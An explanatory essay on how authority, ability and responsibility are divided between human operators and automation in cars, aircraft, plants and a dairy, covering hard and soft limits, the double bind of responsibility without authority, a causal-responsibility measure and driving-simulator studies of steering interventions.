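# Override authority between people and automation, and the double bind of responsibility without authority

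## What an override is, and the terms needed to discuss one

In many machines, such as airliners, trains, power stations, hospital pumps and cars, people share control with automation that can issue its own commands. The person's commands and the automation's usually agree. An override occurs when they conflict and one party's command takes effect against the other's. Engineers decide the outcome of most such conflicts when they design the machine, often years before the person involved operates it. Courts, employers and regulators still tend to hold that person responsible for what happens, whichever command took effect.

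### A lane change

A driver on a motorway begins to steer into the lane on the right, where a faster car is coming up behind, half hidden in the blind spot. The sensors on the driver's car have detected it. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) analyses almost exactly this case. The car's computer has inferred from the driver's behaviour that a lane change is coming and has classified the lane as unsafe. It can sound a warning or work against the steering. If it works against the steering, the car receives two conflicting commands, one to go right and one to stay in its lane.

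Authority is the power to make a command take effect. It can come from the design (whether the steering motor can overpower the driver's arms) or from a rule (traffic law puts the driver in charge), and the two can conflict. Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome, to a court, an employer or the people in the other car. Ability means having the information, skill, time and strength to act well. Control is narrower than authority. Whoever is steering the car at a given moment has control, even if someone else can take over.

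In a car with no electronics, the driver has all of these at once, which is probably why everyday speech doesn't distinguish them. But a driver can easily have one without another. In a vehicle that only beeps a warning, a driver who hasn't noticed the faster car has complete authority over the steering but too little ability to use it well.

*機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* (稲垣, 2018; roughly "Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"), by the same Inagaki, adds a tanker full of petrol directly ahead of the car. The tanker brakes so suddenly that the driver can't stop in time and swerves right without checking the next lane. If the software locks the steering wheel, or turns the road wheels back to keep the car in its lane, the startled driver turns the wheel harder and may hit the tanker while still trying to work out what is going on. The driver has the relevant information and a sensible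 plan, but no authority to carry it out. If the law then holds the driver responsible for the collision, the result is responsibility without authority, which writers on automation call the double bind.

Control and authority can be split in less obvious ways. When a lane-keeping system is on, the software has control because it does most of the steering, while the driver keeps the authority to take the car back by tugging the wheel. Sometimes nobody has control. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, mention crews who don't realise that the autopilot has disconnected, which leaves no one flying the aircraft for a while.

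Tessier and Dehais treat authority as a matter of degree, held by one party relative to another over a particular resource, such as the steering. The weakest grade, access, lets a party use the steering when it is free. Pre-emptability is stronger and lets a party take the steering from the other at any time. A control guarantee is the strongest and prevents the other party from taking it back. When one party in a pair gains authority, the other loses it. If both have only access, each has to wait for the other to let go. If both can pre-empt, they can take the steering from each other indefinitely, which they regard as inefficient or even dangerous. Because authority is defined between pairs, a first officer might be able to take control of an aircraft from the autopilot but not from the captain.

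### Four ways to settle a conflict

A designer who foresees the lane-change conflict can settle it in one of four ways.

1. The person always wins. The car beeps or flashes and does nothing more. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, observes that under this arrangement the driver remains the final authority, because the driver decides whether to act on the warning. The driver may also ignore it, or have no time to respond.
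2. The machine always wins. The software locks the steering wheel or cancels whatever the driver does with it until the lane is clear.
3. The person wins by insisting. The wheel becomes much heavier than usual, but a strong enough push still turns the car.
4. The winner depends on conditions. 稲垣 describes a device against pedal mix-ups in car parks. If image recognition indicates that the car is in a car park and the driver stamps on the accelerator, the device treats this as a foot on the wrong pedal, blocks the acceleration and brakes. Outside a car park that rule doesn't apply, and the same stamp on the pedal makes the car accelerate.

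A hard limit is one that the operator can't exceed through the normal controls. A soft limit warns or resists but gives way if the operator insists, whether by pushing harder, holding a switch down or confirming the command a second time. Inagaki calls these hard and soft protection, using the same distinction of whether the driver can override the system. A hard limit can block a driver who is dodging the tanker, while a soft limit can let a mistaken driver through, and Inagaki says that anyone who adopts a soft limit must be prepared for that driver's accident. He also explains why the car-park device can be hard but lane protection is difficult to make hard. Pressing the wrong pedal is a slip, an unintended action that a machine has a fair chance of recognising. A lane change is deliberate, and sensors can't easily show whether the driver has missed the approaching car, has seen it and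 thinks it far enough away, or has accepted the risk to avoid something worse.

An interlock is logic that blocks a command until stated conditions are met. For example, a microwave oven won't start while its door is open. Pressing the start button harder doesn't help, but the user can meet the condition by closing the door, which makes an interlock one version of the fourth arrangement. The logic responds to a switch or sensor, so it allows the command when the sensor indicates that the door is closed, which nearly always means that it is.

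A bypass means switching off, isolating or defeating a protective system, such as by pulling a circuit breaker, turning a maintenance key or taping down the switch in a microwave door. Hard limits and interlocks can't be overridden through the normal controls, but most can be bypassed. An override counters one command and leaves the protection in place for the next, whereas a bypass removes the protection until somebody restores it, including for people who don't know it is gone.

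*Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for autopilot makers, similarly defines an override as an action by the crew to "prevent, oppose, or alter" what the automation is doing "without first disengaging that function". So pulling on the control column counts as an override only if the pilot has not disconnected the autopilot first. The guidance deals separately with autopilots that disengage under such a pull and those that stay engaged, because an autopilot that stays engaged may keep working against the pilot. The FAA's definition covers only crews acting against automation, and it includes attempts that fail. In the wider sense, automation can also override people, and an override occurs only if the command prevails.

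A machine-initiated takeover occurs when the machine prevails without anyone having asked it to act. Inagaki and Sheridan divide the situations that call for one into two groups. In the first, the person is failing to do something necessary, as when the car ahead brakes hard and the driver doesn't. In the second, the person is doing something that the situation rules out, as in the lane change. The machine has to overcome a command that someone is giving only in the second group.

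A nuisance activation is any warning or intervention that the situation doesn't call for, whatever its cause. The FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), on cockpit alerts, uses narrower terms. It distinguishes a nuisance alert, which comes from a system working as designed in circumstances that don't call for an alert, from a false alert, which comes from a fault in the alerting system or its sensor. The cause makes little difference at first to a driver whose steering wheel stiffens when the lane is empty.

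### The rule of final authority

Traditionally, the person in charge has the last word. In American aviation, the rule is section 91.3 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 91.3). According to eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the government's online text, the pilot in command answers directly for how the aircraft operates and has the last word on it. The rule thus gives the pilot responsibility and authority together. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot "may deviate from any rule of this part to the extent required" to meet it. A pilot who has deviated must send the FAA a written report if the agency asks for one. AOPA's *Who's the Boss*, an article from an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, compares the pilot's position to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail.

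Section 91.3 gives the pilot in command, rather than anyone else, final authority over the aircraft's operation, and lets the pilot deviate from the operating rules in an emergency. It doesn't mention automation. The design standards, which for airliners are in a different part of the regulations, govern whether the control surfaces move when the pilot pulls on the controls. A pilot can therefore hold final authority under Section 91.3 while flying an aircraft with a hard limit in its software.

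Pilots' organisations want the design to follow the rule. In its position paper *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025), IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, asks that crews be able to choose a lower level of automation, disengage a malfunctioning system completely, and take over without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The last condition concerns ability. If only a test pilot could carry out a disconnect procedure in time, an ordinary crew would have formal authority but very little in practice.

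Under the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which Inagaki and Sheridan quote, every driver "shall in all circumstances have his vehicle under control". Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a joint effort of government, industry and universities that began in 1991, adopted the guideline that a driver must be able to override an assistance system while it is acting. Designers who favour "human-centered automation" generally hold that "the human must have final authority over the automation". Inagaki and Sheridan quote this principle but argue that it holds only in some contexts, because people have limits and a machine may detect a danger in time when the person doesn't.

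### Some flight mechanics

Much of the dispute about hard and soft limits concerns aircraft, and it turns on a few quantities.

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the air coming towards it. It is not the angle between the nose and the horizon. An aircraft that is sinking fast with its nose level meets the air from below, so its angle of attack can be large while the view through the windscreen looks normal. Lift depends on this angle and on speed:

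L = ½ · ρ · V² · S · C_L

Here ρ is the air density, V the speed, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient, which increases with the angle of attack up to a point. Lift depends on the square of the speed, so an aircraft that slows to 70 percent of its earlier speed needs about twice the lift coefficient to stay level. The pilot or autopilot increases the coefficient by raising the angle of attack.

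A wing stalls when its angle of attack exceeds a critical value, often around 15 degrees. The air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, and lift drops. A stall is not an engine failure, and more nose-up command makes it worse. Recovery requires reducing the angle of attack, normally by lowering the nose, which goes against instinct when the ground is close.

The load factor is lift divided by weight, expressed in g. It is 1 g in steady level flight. In a level turn it equals one divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so at 60 degrees of bank the wings carry twice the aircraft's weight. The stalling speed rises with the square root of the load factor, so at 2 g it is about 41 percent higher. A pilot who pulls back hard enough on the controls can therefore stall an aircraft well above its usual stalling speed. Large airliners must withstand at least 2.5 g without lasting damage and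 1.5 times that load without breaking.

The flight envelope is the limits on an aircraft's speed, altitude and load. Flight envelope protection is flight-control software that keeps the aircraft within set limits of angle, speed, bank and load.

Such software has the most scope in a fly-by-wire aircraft. Albright (2015), in *Airbus Control Laws*, a pilot's own notes on the subject, explains that in these aircraft no mechanical connection joins the pilot's sidestick to the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that turn the aircraft. Computers read the stick and move the surfaces. The control law is the set of rules by which they turn the one into the other. A very simple law would move the elevator, the panel on the tail that raises and lowers the nose, in proportion to the stick. A more elaborate law treats the position of the stick as a request for a certain load factor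 and moves the elevator by however much it takes to produce it. A hard limit then needs only one more step:

commanded load factor = the smaller of (requested load factor, 2.5 g)

Under that law, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets at most 2.5 g. A soft limit would let the pilot exceed 2.5 g by pulling against a rising force on the controls. Airbus and Boeing have made different choices between these two kinds of limit.

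A control law can also change during a flight. *Flight Control Laws*, from the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, lists Normal, Alternate and Direct Law, plus a mechanical backup, for Airbus aircraft from the A320 to the A380. An aircraft can lose some electronic control if it loses a flight-control computer, a unit that supplies it with data, or several systems at once, such as both engines. The same pull on the stick may then have a different effect, and a limit that was hard under Normal Law may be soft or missing.

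## Checking whether the responsible person has real authority

A rule can grant a person authority that the software doesn't let them use, so a designer has to check what the person responsible for the outcome can actually do, not just what the job description says.

In *Behind Human Error*, a review of accident research for the US Department of Defense, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) describe how managers and designers can put practitioners in the double bind of responsibility without authority. Managers can do this by demanding strict adherence to procedures written elsewhere, and designers by installing a machine that works out the diagnosis and plan by itself. Woods had warned of the problem in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), where he cited earlier cases, including a 1976 report on automation at the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens.

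### Wrong whatever the operator does

Woods and colleagues list three ways a person can be wrong when a machine gives advice. Suppose a diagnostic program recommends that a technician replace a pump. If the technician ignores a correct recommendation, people will say afterwards that the technician should have listened. If the technician follows a wrong one, they will say that a professional should have known better than to trust a program. If the technician has good reason to doubt the recommendation but tries a different repair and fails, they will criticize the failed repair. The technician escapes criticism only by following good advice, or by rejecting bad advice and then solving the problem unaided. Woods and colleagues add that it makes no difference if the designer calls the program's output "advice", because the program still controls how the problem gets solved.

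People who judge the technician know the outcome, which the technician did not know when deciding. Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* reviews experiments on how this knowledge affects judgement. In a 1991 study, Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave anaesthetists descriptions of identical care with different outcomes. The anaesthetists consistently rated the care substandard when the patient did badly and acceptable when the outcome was neutral. In other experiments, people who had learned how an event ended thought that ending more probable than people who hadn't, even after being warned to guard against the effect. So a technician's defence that a decision was reasonable at the time is likely to be less persuasive than it should be.

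In his 1985 article, Woods expected people in this position to respond in one of two ways. Some always reject the machine's output, perhaps by finding grounds to call it unreliable. Others leave every decision to the machine, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. He quotes an account of circuit designers using a layout program that either does the whole job or none of it. When the program finishes with five wires unconnected, the engineer has to connect them without knowing why the program put anything where it did, and ends up rethinking the whole layout. The engineer could always reject the program's layout, but doing so would not help connect the remaining wires.

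### A nuclear plant and an expert system

Woods and colleagues base their account on two investigations. One is a sociological study that Larry Hirschhorn published in 1993. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged utilities to write detailed, comprehensive work procedures. Managers at the plant Hirschhorn studied went further and demanded verbatim compliance with every procedure.

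The procedures sometimes contradicted each other and did not cover every situation. Workers who followed them exactly might not get the job done properly, but waiting for formal permission to deviate slowed the plant down. Workers who deviated without permission were responsible for any rework or safety problem that followed. The regulator could fine operators individually because they held personal licences, yet operators were unsure how much freedom they had to act. The channel for correcting procedures was slow and cumbersome. Woods and colleagues find this unsurprising, since managers who granted changes easily would have seemed to undermine their own policy.

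The workers responded with what Hirschhorn called a covert work system. One of them described it as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". This kept the plant running, but probably hid the faulty procedures from the people who could have corrected them. No machine took away the workers' authority, so a designer who checks only the software could miss the same problem in the manual. FonCSI, a French foundation for industrial safety, was still examining the trade-off in 2022, when it held an expert seminar on how compliance and initiative fit together.

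The other investigation did involve a machine. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who looked for faults with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. In systems of this type, the program asks the user questions and produces a diagnosis from the answers. The user observes and acts for the program, and the user's own thinking about the fault has no effect on the dialogue.

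Woods and colleagues report that this arrangement was very brittle and coped badly with unfamiliar situations, special conditions, mistakes in carrying out instructions, and bugs in the program. Each of these requires somebody to notice that the dialogue has gone wrong and get it back on course. The program couldn't do that, and the design left the technician out of the reasoning they would have needed to do it.

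They found much the same with paper instructions. In studies of nuclear operators during simulated and real accidents, the operators had two kinds of difficulty. Some kept following the instructions when circumstances had changed. Others correctly saw that the instructions no longer fitted, but adapted them badly, for instance by missing a side effect. An employer who punishes both puts the operators in the same position as the technician. Woods and colleagues call the evidence on splitting authority from responsibility limited but consistent, which seems fair. It supports the claim that people handle surprises worse when they have lost authority over the work, but it is much less informative about cases in which a person has only seconds to act.

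### Billings's premise and the objection to it

NASA researcher Charles Billings based his 1991 philosophy of "human-centered" automation on the link between responsibility and authority. Woods and colleagues quote its main claim, that people who are to remain responsible for safe operation "must retain effective authority".

1. The people on the scene will remain responsible for safe operation. For American pilots, Section 91.3 already settles this.
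2. People can answer for safe operation only if they can do what safety requires.
3. Doing so takes effective authority, which means power that works in practice as well as on paper.
4. Designers must therefore leave that authority with the people on the scene. Automation that supplants them, rather than assisting them, breaks this condition.

The conclusion depends on step 1. A manufacturer could also satisfy Billings by building a machine that nobody can overrule and taking responsibility for everything it does. Giving people the last word therefore needs a further reason, usually safety, because people can deal with situations that the designers didn't foresee. The two studies above support that reason. This argument is about which arrangement has fewer accidents, and it is separate from the argument about fairness to the operator.

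The main objection to the safety argument is that people have limited ability and often too little time, like the driver who hasn't noticed the faster car. Woods makes part of this objection himself. People need expertise to spot a machine's bad output, and they keep up that expertise through practice, which they lose when the machine does most of the work. Operators may therefore be least able to use an override when they need it. Whether the machine should then act by itself depends on how often the operator and the machine are each likely to be wrong.

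This objection does not weaken the fairness argument. A driver's lack of time to react may be a good reason to let the car brake, but it is hardly a reason to blame the driver for what the car does next. The objection does show that "effective" authority includes the ability to use it, so a check that covers only who can override whom will pass designs that it should fail.

### Comparing ability, authority and responsibility

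Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, a paper on how people can stay in charge of AI systems, adopt a rule from Flemisch and colleagues that brings ability in. A person's ability to control something should be no smaller than their authority over it, and their authority should be no smaller than their responsibility:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

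A designer can apply this to one task and one situation at a time. The table does so for four people, with rough grades.

| Person | Ability | Authority | Responsibility | Which part fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who hasn't noticed the faster car, in a car that only beeps | Low | Full | Full | Authority exceeds ability |
| Driver swerving round the tanker, with the steering locked | Fair | None | Full | Responsibility exceeds authority |
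| Plant worker under verbatim compliance | High | Low | High | Responsibility exceeds authority |
| Manager who signs off a hiring program's shortlist | Low | Full | Full | Authority exceeds ability |

The hiring manager comes from an example that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use throughout their paper. A program scores video interviews based on candidates' facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice, without explaining the scores to the employer. The employer sets the pass mark and decides whom to hire, so on paper the employer has full authority. But a manager who merely signs the list cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

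Even an excellent driver fails the check if the car sounds its alarm only at the last second or has no steering wheel. A product needs separate verdicts for different conditions, because the same driver may pass on an empty road and fail in heavy traffic ten minutes later. Where the check fails, the designer can raise the person's ability (with an earlier alarm, say), reduce their authority, or move responsibility to someone else. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that only people can bear responsibility, so any share the operator doesn't bear has to go to particular engineers, managers or policymakers.

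Designers sometimes break the rule knowingly. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated driving, engineers let the car take over in an emergency that left the driver too little time to react. Liability law and regulations required that a driver always be able to override the car, so the engineers still let the driver take back control, even though the driver was less able than the car at that moment.

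Nobody can measure a driver's ability and authority on one scale, so the grades in the table are matters of judgement, and a designer under pressure can judge generously. Designers also don't control how much responsibility a person ends up with, because a court or an employer can assign a larger share after an accident than the manual does. The rule is a comparison of what a person could do with what they must answer for, so it doesn't cover how much difference they make. Someone may be skilled, well informed and free to override, and still add almost nothing because the machine is nearly always right.

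### Measuring how much difference the person makes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number for this. They call it causal responsibility. It describes a person's contribution to what happens, which is different from responsibility as having to answer for it, so "causal share" is a clearer name here. The measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses how uncertain something is, in bits:

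H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. For a machine that gives a recommendation and a person who then acts, the person's share is

share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's action, Y is the machine's recommendation, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty left about the action once the recommendation is known. If the recommendation allows an observer to predict the action perfectly, nothing is left and the share is 0. If it doesn't help at all, the share is 1.

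Suppose a program monitors a production line and recommends stopping it in half of all cases and continuing in the other half. An operator who always complies has a share of 0. Another operator goes along with the program 9 times in 10, whichever way it recommends. This operator also stops the line half the time overall, so H(X) is 1 bit. The uncertainty left is

−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

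which gives a share of 47 percent. That is a lot for someone who disagrees once in ten cases. Entropy rises steeply when a near-certainty becomes slightly less certain, so a share of 47 percent shouldn't be read as "the operator decides 47 percent of cases".

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified model of a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless and recommends whether to fire. A human operator sees the recommendation, has some independent evidence, and always makes the final decision. They calculated the results for an ideally rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is. The ratio of the machine's sensitivity to the operator's matters most. Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average reading for a target and the average reading for a harmless object.

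When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share falls below 20 percent. It is close to 0 when the machine is more than three times as sensitive, and close to 100 percent when the machine is less than one third as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is about 40 to 60 percent when both are good and 60 to 80 percent when both are poor. The operator has maximum authority in all these cases. Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human "in the loop" can't by itself guarantee that the human has any real influence, and that some operators may be there only to satisfy the regulations.

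The operator's share also depends on whether the operator and the machine's programmers have similar values. In one set of calculations, the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator, and the operator's share was under 10 percent when their thresholds for firing were similar. When the thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten, as they might if the operator thought killing a civilian far worse than the programmers had assumed, the share rose to between 40 and 50 percent, because the operator relied less on the machine despite its greater sensitivity.

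The measure has several blind spots, and some of them matter a good deal for a designer:

- It counts noise as contribution. An operator who ignored the program and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 percent.
- A share of 0 can mean that the operator wasn't allowed to disagree, or that the operator was free to disagree and sensibly never did. Only the first is a double bind.
- A designer could raise the operator's share by fitting a worse sensor, so a high share isn't worth pursuing for its own sake.
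- It averages over many events. An operator who departs from the recommendation once in a thousand cases has a share of about 1 percent, even if that one departure causes the accident.

Douer and Meyer also acknowledge that the model leaves out time and assumes the system's behaviour stays the same, while real operators learn, get tired and run out of time.

### Blame in a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure at a cheese factory in Israel, where an operator oversees 30 milk containers from a control room. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and signals "empty" for a container that still has milk in it. Pressing the button then ruins the milk.

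An operator who suspects a false alert can walk over, climb a ladder and look inside the container. This takes about 15 minutes and costs the factory about 750 shekels in lost production, while spoiled milk costs an average of 5,040 shekels. Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators estimated that their own sense of whether a container was empty was right 9 times in 10, which is much worse than the sensor. So even when an operator thinks the container still has milk in it, the chance that it does is about 0.2 percent. Pressing the button then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for going to look. The operator does best by always pressing the button, so the alert fully determines the action and the operator's causal share is 0.

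The researchers then described three incidents to five members of staff and asked how responsible the operator was for the loss. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert and the factory lost 2,000 litres, worth 10,000 shekels. A control-room operator thought the operator in the story had little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker held the operator fully or almost fully responsible. In the second, the container had been filled some hours before, and only 400 litres were lost. The supervisor and the two managers held the operator only partly responsible. The loss was smaller but the alert was also more plausible, so the comparison can't show how much the outcome alone affected their judgments.

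In the third incident the operator doubted the alert, checked the container and found it empty. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker held the operator responsible for the 15-minute delay, even though most of the five thought checking had been right. So the supervisor and the finance chief blamed the operator both for trusting a false alert and for doubting a true one, which is very close to the trap that Woods and colleagues describe.

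Five people in one factory are very little evidence, and Douer and colleagues call the responses anecdotal. But they report a similar pattern from an earlier laboratory experiment with an automated decision aid, where participants assigned more responsibility to another person than to themselves in the same situation. They compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances.

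The managers may not have been simply mistaken. Another measure, which Douer and Meyer discuss and set aside, scores responsibility for a single event as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the person's action to make the difference. In the first incident N is 0, because the milk would have survived if the operator hadn't pressed the button, so the operator scores 100 percent. The managers were judging one ruined container in hindsight, whereas the causal share describes a policy over thousands of alerts. An employer deciding whether to discipline someone should probably care more about the policy, since the operator was following the best one available.

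The calculation also includes only two options for the operator, pressing the button or climbing the ladder. The shift supervisor pointed out a third, calling him. He had filled that container himself half an hour earlier, and a full container lasts about four hours. On the factory's average costs, going to look is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13 percent, and for this container the chance may well have been higher. The operator had the authority to check but didn't know the container had just been filled, which would have made checking worthwhile. Showing the time of the last filling beside each alert would have supplied that information.

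## Deciding when a machine may act without or against its operator

The dairy's alerts changed nothing until the operator pressed the button, but automatic brakes and motorised steering can act without anyone's agreement. Their designer therefore has to decide when they may act and whether the person can stop them.

Inagaki and Sheridan estimate how often each arrangement would prevent an accident and how often it would interfere wrongly. They argue that if machines never made mistakes, it would be almost obvious that the machine should act, because people sometimes ignore warnings and always need time to interpret them. Their analysis therefore assumes a machine that makes mistakes, and it covers both missing and harmful actions.

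### A driver who doesn't brake

The car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. The driver may not have noticed, may have misjudged the situation, or may understand it perfectly and have too little time. The software first classifies the traffic as safe or unsafe. If the traffic is unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking, and if not, it sounds a warning or applies the brakes. The result depends on four probabilities:

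- h, that the software recognises a real hazard
- f, that it registers a hazard when there is none
- n, that it correctly registers that the driver isn't braking
- r, that a driver who hears the warning responds to it

The chance of preventing the accident is then

with a warning: h · n · r

with automatic braking: h · n

Automatic braking can't do worse than a warning here, because r is at most 1. The formulas assume that automatic braking always prevents the accident, but some real systems brake so late that they only reduce the damage.

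When the traffic is safe, the chance of a wrong intervention is f · n for both designs, but the consequences differ. A false warning annoys the driver and may make them distrust the system, while sudden braking on a clear road could cause a rear-end collision. The software could reduce f by waiting to collect more data, but the delay would hurt the warning more than the automatic brakes because a driver needs time to react.

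### A driver who steers into danger

For a lane change, the software first detects that the driver is about to move over and then checks whether the lane is clear. *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) describes an algorithm that counts a truck driver's glances at the side mirror over the previous 10 seconds. It can detect the intention to change lanes a couple of seconds before the driver begins.

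Let d be the probability that the software detects the driver's intention, and keep h and f as before. Let w be the probability that a driver gives up the lane change on hearing a warning, and g the probability that a driver gives up on feeling the steering wheel resist. The chance of preventing a collision is

with a warning: d · h · w

with a soft limit: d · h · g

with a hard limit: d · h

When the lane is clear, the chance of a wrong intervention is d · f in all three designs, so a hard limit interferes no more often than a warning. Each mistake is more serious with a hard limit, though, because the driver can't override it.

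Inagaki and Sheridan give two reasons why f is hard to reduce. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed hazards, and drivers differ in skill and in how large a gap they consider safe, so no single threshold suits everyone.

The software can also misjudge the driver's intention. A driver who wasn't planning to change lanes will find an unnecessary warning annoying, but may never notice a silent steering limit, which can only be felt by turning the wheel. That advantage disappears if the system also makes a sound when it activates.

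### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose drivers make 10,000 lane changes, of which 100 would end in a collision if nothing intervened. The software detects the driver's intention 95 percent of the time (d = 0.95) and recognises a hazard 98 percent of the time (h = 0.98). It wrongly detects a hazard in 5 percent of clear lanes (f = 0.05). Three quarters of drivers abandon the lane change when the wheel resists (g = 0.75).

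| | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 100 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.75 ≈ 70 | 100 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 93 |
| Safe lane changes affected | 9,900 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 470, resisted | 9,900 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 470, blocked |

The hard limit prevents about 23 more collisions, but blocks 470 lane changes that drivers could have completed under the soft limit. Let k be the average harm of a blocked safe change, as a fraction of the harm of a collision. The two designs do equally well when 470 · k = 23.3, which gives

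k = 23.3 / 470 ≈ 0.05

The hard limit is better only if blocking a safe lane change does, on average, less than about 5 percent of the harm of a collision. Most blocked changes would delay the driver a few seconds or make them miss an exit, which is far less harmful than that. But if one blocked driver in 20 crashed as a result, the hard limit would have no advantage.

The break-even depends heavily on the assumptions:

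- If only 10 of the 10,000 lane changes were unsafe, it would fall to about 0.5 percent. An unsafe rate of 1 in 100 is probably high for real traffic.
- If the software registered false hazards half as often, it would rise to about 10 percent.
- The calculation assumes that every driver with a clear lane pushes through a false resistance. If three quarters of them gave up too, the soft limit would also stop many safe changes, and the break-even would rise to about 20 percent.
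- Better detection of the driver's intention wouldn't change it, because the software would then stop more unsafe changes and more safe ones in the same proportion.

A driver who changes lanes ten times a day would experience a false block about every two days, and might well look for a way to switch the system off.

The model also has no obstacle in front of the car, so it counts every blocked change into an occupied lane as an accident prevented, even if the driver was swerving round the braking tanker. Experiments at the University of Tsukuba in Japan tested both the main comparison and the case the model omits.

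### Experiments in a driving simulator

*Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared three ways to protect a driver from a vehicle in the blind spot: a warning sound, a heavier steering wheel (a soft limit), and a hard limit that cancelled the driver's steering. The hard limit prevented collisions best, and the other two did about equally well. In the notation above, this suggests that w and g were similar, and that a heavier wheel was little better than a sound at changing a driver's mind.

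Muslim and Itoh's *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems* reports three further experiments. In the second, 40 people drove at 80 km/h in a simulator and came up behind slower cars, which gave them a reason to overtake. Each driver met four hazards in the next lane. Ten drivers had no help, ten had a system that made the wheel harder to turn, and ten had automatic steering that disconnected the wheel and kept the car in its lane. The last ten had a mixed system that steered automatically when the other vehicle was in the blind spot and otherwise made the wheel harder to turn.

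In 40 encounters per group, unaided drivers had 27 collisions, those with resistance 10, those with the mixed system 5, and those with automatic steering none. The resistance group avoided a collision in 30 of its 40 encounters, which resembles the 75 percent in the worked example, but some of those drivers would have avoided one anyway, as the unaided group did 13 times.

The experiment's conditions favoured automatic steering. The systems could detect every type of hazard included, and the mixed system, for example, did not intervene in harmless lane changes. The experiment therefore measured what a hard limit can prevent, but not the harm from false blocks. The simulator's screens also hid the blind spot, so drivers couldn't check it by looking over their shoulder.

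Resistance had one advantage in that drivers braked sooner after they started to steer. Those who had it, or the mixed system, took an average of 0.88 seconds, compared with 1.03 seconds for drivers with automatic steering and 1.22 seconds for those without help. Drivers with automatic steering also turned the disconnected wheel the furthest, which Muslim and Itoh interpret as a sign that these drivers didn't understand what the system was doing.

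### Hazards that the system can't detect

The first of the three experiments included hazards that the systems were not designed for. Half of its 48 drivers had resistance and half had automatic steering, and both groups had practised only on hazards that their system could handle. Each group then met 96 hazards. Drivers with resistance had 39 collisions and drivers with automatic steering had 43.

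These totals combine two very different conditions. *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020), a doctoral thesis by the author cited earlier under the surname Muslim, separates them. Each number in the table is a count of collisions in 48 encounters.

| Hazards | Type of collision | Resistance | Automatic steering |
|---|---|---|---|
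| Within the system's design | With a vehicle in the next lane | 6 | 0 |
| Within the system's design | With the car ahead | 1 | 3 |
| Outside the system's design | With a vehicle in the next lane | 23 | 20 |
| Outside the system's design | With the car ahead | 9 | 20 |

For hazards within the design, automatic steering led to 3 collisions and resistance to 7. Outside it, the order reversed, with 40 and 32.

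One of the two hazards outside the design was a car approaching at 100 km/h. Drivers could see it in the mirror but didn't know that neither system could detect it. The other hazard resembled the tanker case. The system intervened because a motorcycle was in the blind spot, and then the car ahead suddenly stopped. Braking alone was almost never enough, so drivers had to steer, but those with automatic steering couldn't. They hit the car ahead more than twice as often as drivers who could still steer.

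The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show whether either system was worse than having no system. It is relevant to a worry among regulators that drivers will stop paying attention if a car protects them. Inagaki argues that this is unlikely with automatic emergency braking, because the braking lasts only a few seconds and relying on it doesn't free up time for anything else. But drivers could also save effort before the emergency, by checking the mirror less carefully. Alzamili concludes that drivers performed worse when they overestimated what their system could do, which is consistent with that possibility.

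### Mistakes that resistance doesn't correct

The mixed system gives the machine more authority where the driver has less ability, which is a sensible way to apply the rule that authority shouldn't exceed ability. But it treats drivers as able whenever they can see the other vehicle, even though they may still misjudge it.

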